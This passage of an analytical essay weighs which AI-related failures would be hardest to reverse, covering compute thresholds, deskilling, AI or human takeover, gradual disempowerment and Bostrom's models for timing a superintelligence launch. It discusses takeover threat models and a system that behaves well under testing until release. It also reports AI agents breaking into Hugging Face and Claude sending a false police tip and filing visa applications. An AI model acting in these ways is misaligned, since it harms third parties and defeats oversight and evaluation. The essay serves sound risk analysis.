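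The same problem would complicate recovery from an attempted capture. A government could arrest a company's leaders and seize its data centres, and still not know whether someone had kept a copy of an AI system loyal to those leaders. The copy would be useless without chips to run it on. The danger would be greatest in the first months, because newer systems would gradually overtake the copy.

### Methods that nobody can unlearn

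Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Estimates that Barnett collects put the reduction at 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Governments can restrict further research, but they can't make researchers forget methods they already know.

The difference strongly affects how long a limit on training would work. The table is for a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today, assuming progress continues at a constant rate. The last column is for one consumer graphics chip doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year.

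| Yearly reduction | Time for a tenfold reduction | Operations needed after three years | Time until one consumer chip could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 4 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 years |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 10²³ | 4.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 years |

The times in the last column are probably too short. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Someone with a few chips would then gain far less from new methods than the leading companies do.

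Progress in AI has already weakened rules based on a fixed threshold of computing power. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms, though it still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his conclusion that the amount of computing power used in training is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

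When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, it called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that a rule based only on that number can miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said such a rule had failed to cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. At the rates in the table, lowering the threshold tenfold delays the problem by between seven months and about two years.

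Lawmakers could measure something else, but new training methods can undermine other measures too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, with the gains coming from the later stages. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more of that later training, which may carry its own risks.

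Some readers took Anthropic's disclosure to mean that monitoring chips may soon be pointless. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that small, unmonitored clusters might already be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models and that the largest ones may have used more.

The worry also seems premature because a run of 10²⁶ operations still requires about 29,000 chips for 100 days, if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Inspectors could probably find that many chips in one place. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 2,900, which would be easier to hide or split among several sites. So a law that relies on a 10²⁶ threshold is already out of date, but a system for finding and monitoring large clusters would still detect most attempts to train a leading model.

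Barnett's "almost impossible" applies to the knowledge itself, but how much time it leaves is very uncertain, and governments might be able to extend that time. He thinks so few people can advance the most capable AI that governments could keep track of them. Tracking people would stop working if AI systems did the research. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms.

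### Services that companies have withdrawn

Companies can change or switch off AI that runs on their own servers, and they have often done so. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The company restored the previous version within days. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic cut off its internal tests from the live internet after Claude had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and started visa applications on a government website.

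Regulators can also force a withdrawal. California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on who holds the weights. Meta took down the public demonstration of its science model Galactica in November 2022, three days after launch, because the model wrote convincing falsehoods. But Meta had also published the weights, so people could keep using the model, though it was too weak for this to matter much.

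A service is harder to withdraw once people depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or companion. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it did. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day by then.

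This supports Barnett's rating of dependence as difficult but not impossible to reverse. A minority of users made a large company back down, but the company got its way six months later because most people had moved to newer AI. A government that wanted people to use less capable AI, or none, would have no such replacement to offer.

### Lost skills

People can also lose the ability to do a job without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to AI in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help detect adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients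 after.

The doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to the AI's help, but the study can't rule out other causes. The centres performed about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, so the doctors were much busier. The study is decent evidence that skills can slip quickly, but three months is too short to tell whether the doctors would have regained theirs with practice.

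Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that a loss of skill can become close to permanent. Their model follows two quantities between 0 and 1: people's skill, *H*, and the share of work they hand to AI, *D*. Skill changes at the rate

*α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning, which requires practice, so it stops if people delegate all their work. It is faster for people who already have some skill. The small number *ε*, usually 0.01, represents what people can learn from scratch. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate too.

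In simulations, people's average skill drops sharply as AI approaches the level of a human expert. It stays above 0.8 when the AI is less than 80% as good as the expert, but falls to 0.59 at 85% and 0.16 at 90%. Using benchmark scores, Park and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had reached 86% by March 2023. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from their equations and has not been observed.

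Once people have almost no skill left, it barely recovers at first, even if they stop using AI altogether (*D* = 0). If *ε* is 0.01, people who have lost all their skill learn at a rate of 0.01*α*, while people with half of it left learn about 25 times as fast. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

Their own equation implies that recovery would be slow but wouldn't take centuries, because each bit of regained skill speeds up further learning. Skill takes about 4.6/*α* to go from zero to half, and about 2.2/*α* to go from half to 90%. So if doctors needed five years for the second stage, they would need about ten and a half for the first. Park and colleagues also tested a value of *ε* 25 times as large, and recovery time fell only from 78 time units to 28.

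The model would produce a timescale of centuries only if learning were extremely slow at every stage. Park and colleagues fitted it to maths scores in 15 countries and got a learning rate *α* of 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, getting from zero to half would take about 350 years and getting from half to 90% about another 170, which doesn't resemble any real school system. They also used the spread of the internet to measure delegation, because most of the scores date from before people had chatbots.

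In the model, complete dependence lasts mainly because people keep delegating to AI. The AI does the work better than they can, so they have little reason to practise, and without practice they never catch up. Rules could change this, since people are held back more by unwillingness to practise than by inability to learn. In the simulations, requiring people to do a fifth of their work without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31.

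An experiment with students, which Park and colleagues cite, also suggests that the effect on skills depends largely on how people use AI. Students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such drop. But these students were learning the material for the first time, so the result shows a failure to gain a skill rather than the loss of one.

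Lost skills would make capture harder to reverse. If AI had done the work of officials and soldiers for a generation, a new government might have to keep the previous ruler's AI running while training people to replace it. The skills most worth protecting may therefore be those needed to run a country's essential services and to inspect the AI systems.

### Money already spent

Barnett also worries about investments that pay off only if AI keeps improving. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Both companies have committed to spend far more. In September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's computing deals at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517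 billion. In November, a securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments by Anthropic, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

Money already spent changes who loses from a restriction, and by how much, even though in principle it shouldn't affect a decision because nobody can get it back. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and would earn $3.5 billion a year for five years. Its owners expect a profit of $2.5 billion, but a halt to more advanced AI would cut the centre's earnings to $2 billion a year. If the government announces the halt before construction, the owners cancel the project and lose only the expected profit. If it waits until the building is finished, they keep the centre running and lose $5 billion overall, which is $7.5 billion worse than they had planned and gives them three times as much reason to fight the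 restriction.

This makes a halt politically harder but not impossible. Under Barnett's plan, companies could keep selling access to existing models, so data centres would keep part of their value. Inspection is also easier because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large sites, which are easy to find, though Barnett warns that the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly.

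Chips also become outdated within several years, unlike a railway gauge, so owners have to keep investing. If spending doubled every year from now on, about seven-eighths of the total spent by the end of 2029 would still be unspent today. Companies could still respond to new rules by building less. Long-term contracts reduce that freedom, because a company that has agreed to buy computing power for years may have to pay for it even if a government bans the training it was meant for.

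## Which failures would be hardest to recover from?

An unlikely failure that nobody can repair may matter more than a likely one that people can. A simple way to compare them is

lasting loss = probability × severity × (1 − chance of recovery),

where severity is the harm done if nobody ever corrects the failure. Suppose a failure has a 10% probability, a severity of 100 and a 90% chance of recovery. Its lasting loss is 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1. If an equally severe failure has a probability of only 2%, but a 10% chance of recovery, its lasting loss is 0.02 × 100 × 0.9 = 1.8. It matters almost twice as much, although it is five times less likely. The formula leaves out whatever people suffer before they recover, so anyone comparing policies has to add that separately.

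*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses nearly the same formula. It multiplies the probability of a catastrophe involving AI by the chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction, an irreparable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Recovery requires avoiding all three, but it doesn't require rebuilding today's institutions. The paper adds a separate term for permanent losses without a catastrophe, because people might lose their influence gradually.

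The average chance of recovery can also be a misleading way to judge a policy. If the two failures above are the only ones possible and can't both happen, the chance of recovering from a failure is about 77%. A policy that halves the chance of the likelier failure lowers that figure to 67%, because the failure that is hard to repair now makes up more of the remaining risk. But the policy is still an improvement, because it reduces total lasting loss from 2.8 to 2.3.

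### How long recovery takes

If people have a constant 5% chance each year of recovering from a failure, it lasts 20 years on average. If the chance is 0.1%, it lasts 1,000 years on average. A 1% risk of the longer failure therefore adds 10 years of expected harm, compared with two years for a 10% risk of the shorter one.

Often nobody will know how likely a captured government is to end in a given year. Autocratic regimes ended at a rate of about 5% a year between 1946 and 2010, but AI might make some of them far more durable. If there is a 90% chance that a captured government faces the 5% rate and a 10% chance that it faces a 0.1% rate, its expected duration is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118 years, of which 100 come from the less likely case.

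Waiting to find out whether the government is the durable kind takes a long time. If it is still in place after 20 years, the chance that it is durable has risen only from 10% to about 23%. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by some arbitrary date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains, which depends on what could reverse the outcome and who would be left to try.

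| Outcome | What could reverse it | Who would be left to try |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nobody |
| Takeover by AI | A flaw in the AI, rival AI systems, or a decision by the AI to return power | Any survivors, probably with little power |
| Capture by a small group | Defections, foreign rivals, a split among the rulers, or a ruler's death or change of heart | Most of the population, but with little power |
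| Gradual loss of human influence | New laws, protest, or a return of decisions to people | Everyone, if they notice in time and still know how to govern |
| Worldwide ban with strong enforcement | Repeal, an expiry date, or withdrawal by major states | Everyone, unless the enforcers seize power |

### Extinction and replacement

Humans can't recover from extinction, but another civilisation might replace theirs. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, because Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe.

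If both chances are exactly 50%, this part of the universe has only a 25% chance of staying empty. Someone who thinks any replacement would be as good as human civilisation would then value preventing extinction about 75% less, which is the reduction MacAskill suggests. In the formula, replacement lowers the severity of extinction for people who care about the very distant future, but it doesn't raise the chance of recovery or help the people who die.

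AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own, whether or not it killed everyone. So anyone who thinks AI takeover would be bad for the very long run must believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill expects most readers to believe this, but he sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to judge whether the future would go better under American or Chinese dominance. Capture also changes who shapes the future, so people who fear AI takeover because of how it would affect distant generations can't dismiss capture just because its effects are hard to predict.

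### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, leans towards the view that a takeover by a person would be worse than one by AI. He argues that evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded selfishness in people, whereas developers train AI to be helpful and honest and can monitor it far more closely. He also thinks AI would be less likely to blunder, though a human ruler could avoid many mistakes by following an AI's advice.

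However, neither a person nor an AI that seized power would be typical. An AI takeover would suggest that training had failed. The people most willing to seize power are often narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson considers less likely in AI.

Even if AI systems had better values than people on average, the AI systems that seized power could have worse values than the people who did. Suppose we score everyone's values, with higher scores being better, and the scores follow bell curves. People average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 70 with a standard deviation of 30, because we know much less about what they will value. If only those scoring below 40 would seize power, the people who did so would average about 35 and the AI systems about 24.

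Davidson thinks the selection is weaker than this for AI. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts human control, and developers could fail to teach it to accept control while still giving it fairly good goals. If an AI's acceptance of control were completely unrelated to how good its goals are, AI rulers in the example would still average 70.

He also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. He expected developers to train later models mainly on automated tasks, which reward getting things done more than kindness, so AI rulers might use much of the future for things of no value to people. A human ruler might also behave better once secure, because they would have less to gain from mistreating others.

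In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several commenters thought that which takeover would be worse depends on how hard it is to align AI. An AI that takes over may still have mostly decent values if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and many possible goals would lead to human extinction as a side effect.

One commenter argued that a human ruler would be much less likely to cause extinction, because people nearly always want something from other people, even if only their fear. Another replied that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with AI might kill more than 95% of humanity. The answer was that even this would be very different from extinction, because survivors could still bring about something better.

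Davidson's case is mainly about severity, while this last point is about recovery. Suppose capture has a severity of 100 and a 30% chance of recovery, while AI takeover has a severity of 80 and a 5% chance. If each is certain to happen, multiplying severity by the chance of not recovering gives a lasting loss of 70 for capture and 76 for AI takeover. With these chances of recovery, AI takeover would cause the smaller lasting loss only if it were more than 26% less severe than capture. Davidson could therefore be right about the rulers' values even if capture were easier to correct.

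Recovering from a human ruler may get harder with time, though. Commenters noted that people have to sleep, have only one body and eventually die, but a ruler with advanced AI might overcome some of these limits. Capture could also turn into AI takeover if the ruler's AI proved disloyal. Better protection of model weights would reduce both risks. One commenter argued that it would also help keep bad rulers from gaining control, since anyone able and willing to steal weights from a major company or government is likely to rule badly.

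### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People might also lose control without anyone taking it from them. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could slowly make people unnecessary to the economy, culture and the state. For example, a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent citizens whose work it no longer needed. AI could also give that government more influence over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues consider this loss of control global and permanent, and think it could plausibly lead to extinction. They argue that building AI systems that do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent the loss, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

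A post on the Alignment Forum, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people would still own the machines. If AI earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI did earn wages, governments could tax them. Most people might lose their influence, but the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies would have the means and motive to keep theirs, so the likely result would be extreme concentration of power. The post's guess is that a future in which well-aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

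The post also argues that a gradual loss would be easier to correct, because people could study it as it developed and use AI to help them respond. A coup or an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late.

In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author of the paper it discusses argued that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that people can lose real power while keeping it formally. For example, British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early monarchs had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money, but today's monarch has almost no such power.

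Another commenter answered that monarchs didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after a civil war, his son accepted tighter limits to restore the monarchy, and James II lost the throne after defying Parliament. On this reading, the closest parallel is a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. This history gives us reason to expect that powerful people will notice their decline and resist it. It offers less hope of recovery, since the monarchs who resisted didn't regain their old powers.

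Jedlička also expects resistance, and thinks it could start before the technology arrives. If people believe AI is about to displace them, they could cause enough conflict to stop or redirect its spread. But a small group might also gain power from that conflict by promising order.

Recovery would be harder if every country lost influence in the same way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to its many parts, which tended to fail for different reasons. If ten countries each had an independent 20% chance of losing control to AI, the chance of all ten losing it would be about one in ten million. If they all relied on the same few AI systems and failed together, the chance would be 20%. The paper adds that people could lose the capacity to set goals as well as to achieve them. They might then not realise there was anything to recover.

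Institutions may also reach a point after which they no longer try to recover. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests that once governments have lost enough human expertise, rebuilding it would mean paying people to do work that AI already does better. In Sahoo's simulations, governments reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if they give people formal ways to contest AI decisions and reserve some attention for long-term problems. No government has yet handed over this much to AI, so the dates depend on the model's assumptions. The argument is still a reason to expect that a gradual loss would be fairly easy to correct at first and much harder later.

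### A ban that outlives its purpose

A worldwide ban on more advanced AI could also turn out to be a mistake, for example if it held back new medicines that would have saved lives. Governments could repeal the ban, and researchers would still know how to build AI. The greater danger is the organisation that enforces it, because a body with the power to stop everyone from building AI might use that power for other purposes.

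The powers enforcers need depend on what they have to find. Inspecting a few large data centres doesn't require watching ordinary people. But training needs fewer chips as algorithms improve, so a long ban would also have to restrict research or extend inspections to private computers.

One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* could not think of an adequate government response to such dangerous technologies that didn't resemble a "dystopian totalitarian surveillance state". The commenter preferred that people let one another's AI scan their computers and report only what crossed an agreed limit. This would spread enforcement power among many people, but it would work only if nearly everyone took part.

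Countries could also leave enforcement to AI. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes treaties under which two countries build all their military and police AI to uphold the terms, and each verifies that the other has done so. In principle such a treaty could last indefinitely, though he notes that countries might prefer one that doesn't. If a ban worked this way and had no exit clause, the signatories might be unable to repeal it even if they all came to regret it. A ban that expired unless renewed would be much easier to correct, provided the AI stopped enforcing it once it expired.

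### Is capture by careless or selfish people special?

People often conflate three reasons to fear capture by careless or selfish people. Careless people cause more accidents, which makes failure more likely, and some rulers are cruel, which makes failure more severe. People who want to keep power also suppress attempts to correct them, which lowers the chance of recovery.

Even without capture, a careless company that obeys the courts could release AI that it can't control. If the accident led to an AI takeover, it would no longer matter who had run the company, so the risk is a reason to develop AI more safely whoever controls it.

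Cruelty could make capture far worse, but it doesn't by itself make capture last. Many cruel governments have fallen, and a selfish ruler need not be cruel. Cruelty matters most when combined with suppression, because people might then suffer for centuries instead of years.

Suppression is therefore the only one of the three that directly makes capture hard to reverse. This is partly true by definition, since capture means a group has escaped outside checks. The claim is informative only if AI helps such a group stay beyond those checks for longer than past rulers did, which seems plausible if AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Even so, capture is only among the hardest failures to reverse, because extinction leaves nobody to recover and AI takeover might do the same.

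Well-meaning rulers can suppress correction too, perhaps because they believe their critics would cause a disaster. Suppose a selfish ruler does harm with a severity of 100, but opponents have a 50% chance of reversing it. A kinder ruler makes mistakes with a severity of only 60, but builds AI that nobody can overrule, which leaves a 10% chance of recovery. The expected lasting harm is 50 under the selfish ruler and 54 under the kinder one.

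Errors could become permanent even if no ruler imposed them. MacAskill suggests that, if people could alter their own minds, communities might press their members to become incapable of reconsidering views the community finds abhorrent, some of which might be right. If a conscientious government in 1850 had been able to fix its voting laws forever, it would almost certainly have excluded women.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, want the people with the most power over superintelligence to be "responsible, competent, and accountable". Good intentions and competence make serious mistakes less likely, but only accountability lets others correct the mistakes that even a good, competent leader misses.

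## Does irreversibility favour delay or speed?

Accountable leaders would still have to decide when to build superintelligence. People who want to wait and people who want to hurry both appeal to irreversibility. The first group argues that nobody could undo it if superintelligence killed everyone, while the second argues that deaths from disease and old age during the wait are also permanent.

### The case for waiting

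In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, which they think would almost certainly kill everyone. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, they want a worldwide delay until someone can guarantee its alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes a draft treaty in the book's online resources. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that the treaty would have no end date, though Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could first help the world prepare for it.

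Advocates of a halt argue that governments could lift an unnecessary one later, having lost some years of AI's benefits, but that if they wrongly let development continue, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *India's World* calls this "an experiment with no undo button".

Testing may not remove the danger, because if the first real test of superintelligence goes wrong, there may be no chance to run another. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this problem to that of designing space probes, as Adler's review of the book explains. Engineers on Earth can only approximate the conditions a probe will meet when it enters the Martian atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its designers hadn't anticipated them all. Similarly, an AI system too weak to defeat humanity may not show how a stronger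 one would behave.

Lawfare's reviewer objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last matters most for timing, because if weaker systems cause visible but limited harm first, governments could still halt development then, and an immediate halt would be less urgent.

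Bostrom himself made an earlier argument for delay that doesn't require near-certain doom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk, because so many people could live in the future. Suppose civilisation could last a billion equally good years. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years. The argument works only if waiting reduces the risk, and it gives almost no weight to what people alive today lose by waiting.

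### Deaths during a delay

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

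(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on ending ageing. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

If superintelligence has a 90% chance of killing everyone immediately and otherwise gives each person 1,400 years, life expectancy is still 140 years. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter pointed out that life expectancy would be the same if superintelligence were certain to kill 90% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find that outcome horrible, but anyone who cares about future generations should prefer it to a 90% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

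Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing part of the population differently from letting technology progress, even if the numbers match.

### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying. Everyone has the same yearly chance of dying, which is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the risk falls continuously at a rate *r* (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), his equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk first drops to

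(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it by 5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting adds only 1.25 points to expected deaths and is clearly better. After 9.4 years, the risk is about 19%, and waiting another year would lose about as many lives as it saved.

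| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Best delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

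(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter spotted the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The delays in the 50% column are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the first year's wait removes half a percentage point, less than the 1.25 points needed to make waiting worthwhile. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it is down to 5% after one year, and there is soon too little left to justify waiting longer.

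Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares partly about facts. With a starting risk of 99% and no safety progress, the best choice in this model is never to launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 35.5 years. The launch would then still have a 69% chance of killing everyone, but another year of research would reduce the risk too little to justify waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares would be unlikely to accept that, so they also disagree with the model's standard for which risks are worth taking.

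The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be about 200 million, more than three times Bostrom's own figure of 62 million. This is because the model applies the same death rate every year, whereas many people alive today are young and most of them will die decades from now. A rate of 1% a year would be more realistic for the next decade or so, allowing for the ageing of today's population. At that rate, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay would be almost nine years instead of eight months.

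Bostrom also varies how people value their future. For the same 20% risk, if people discount later years by 3% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries they might gain count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If each extra year is worth somewhat less to people who already expect a long life, the best delay is 1.1 years. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years before these changes, and the same changes make it 11.3, then 6.7, then 8.4 years. Bostrom warns in his preamble that the model does not give a precise date.

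The best launch date also varies by person. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying gains from a launch once the risk is below about 48%, while someone with a 0.2% chance should wait until it is near 1%. Bostrom argues that policies giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

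Better medicine could make waiting much less deadly. Bostrom estimates that if we knew age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a 10-year delay does now. Several commenters complained that he never estimates how likely such a slowdown is. Others suggested preserving people's brains at death, in the hope that later technology could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either area would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation and that research on ageing has been slow.

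### Replacing a date with tests

In these models, someone could fix the launch date years ahead, but Bostrom's version with safety tests replaces the date with a rule. When AGI first exists, its risk is unknown but equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work reduces the risk by a fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its remaining risk.

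At his assumed rate of progress, the first test comes after about two months, when research has lowered the average risk to 40%. The estimate drops to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. The best policy is to launch fairly soon after repeated passes and to keep working after repeated failures. Like the biologists' study of the valley, the tests are valuable because the decision can depend on the result.

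Passing a test once is weak evidence of safety, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The model also assumes that dangerous systems are more likely to fail, which would not hold for a system that recognised the test and behaved well until its release. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, which companies in a race might not be.

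### Counting future people

Bostrom's models leave out everyone who isn't born yet. He says he did this to keep the paper from growing even longer, and cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that weighs the risk from launching superintelligence against the other existential risks that accumulate during a delay.

By the same reasoning, the best length of delay depends heavily on whose interests count. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, and superintelligence would remove them. Suppose also that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If only survival matters, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the risk is below 1%. For people alive today, Bostrom's model gives eight months. But if the other dangers have a 1% chance each year of ending civilisation, the best delay for survival is only about eight years.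 Concern for future generations therefore favours a long delay only if the world is reasonably safe from other dangers in the meantime.

Even people who aren't selfless can prefer a longer wait than Bostrom's. One commenter reran his model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With the same 20% risk, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. The extra wait cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every delay in the table would be at least 28 years.

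### Counting capture

The basic models also omit capture, since people in them either die or enjoy long lives. One commenter thought the models neglected a more likely failure, in which AI obeys the powerful and they dominate everyone else forever. Another replied that rulers whose machines did all the work would have no economic reason to keep servants, but that cruel rulers could still do so.

Ignoring the chance that a small group captures superintelligence makes an early launch look better than it should, even if waiting does nothing to prevent capture. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a group takes control, keeps the resulting medicine to itself and leaves everyone else to live out an ordinary 40 years. People who die during a delay then lose less on average, because they might never have had the longer life. With a 20% extinction risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best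 delay rises from eight months to about four years.

The result is more extreme if only a few people ever benefit. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else for 40, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Launching would then be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction was below about 1 in 80,000.

Capture could also be worse than death. If life under the new rulers were as bad as life after a successful launch is good, each percentage point of capture risk would be twice as harmful in the model as a percentage point of extinction risk.

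Delay could also increase the risk of capture, for example by letting careless developers catch up. If the extinction risk is 20% and each year of waiting adds two percentage points to the chance of capture, the added risk would cancel almost all of the safety gained by waiting. The effect of delay on who controls superintelligence may therefore matter as much as its effect on technical safety, but Bostrom's timing models don't include the effect on control.

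### Who agreed to the surgery?

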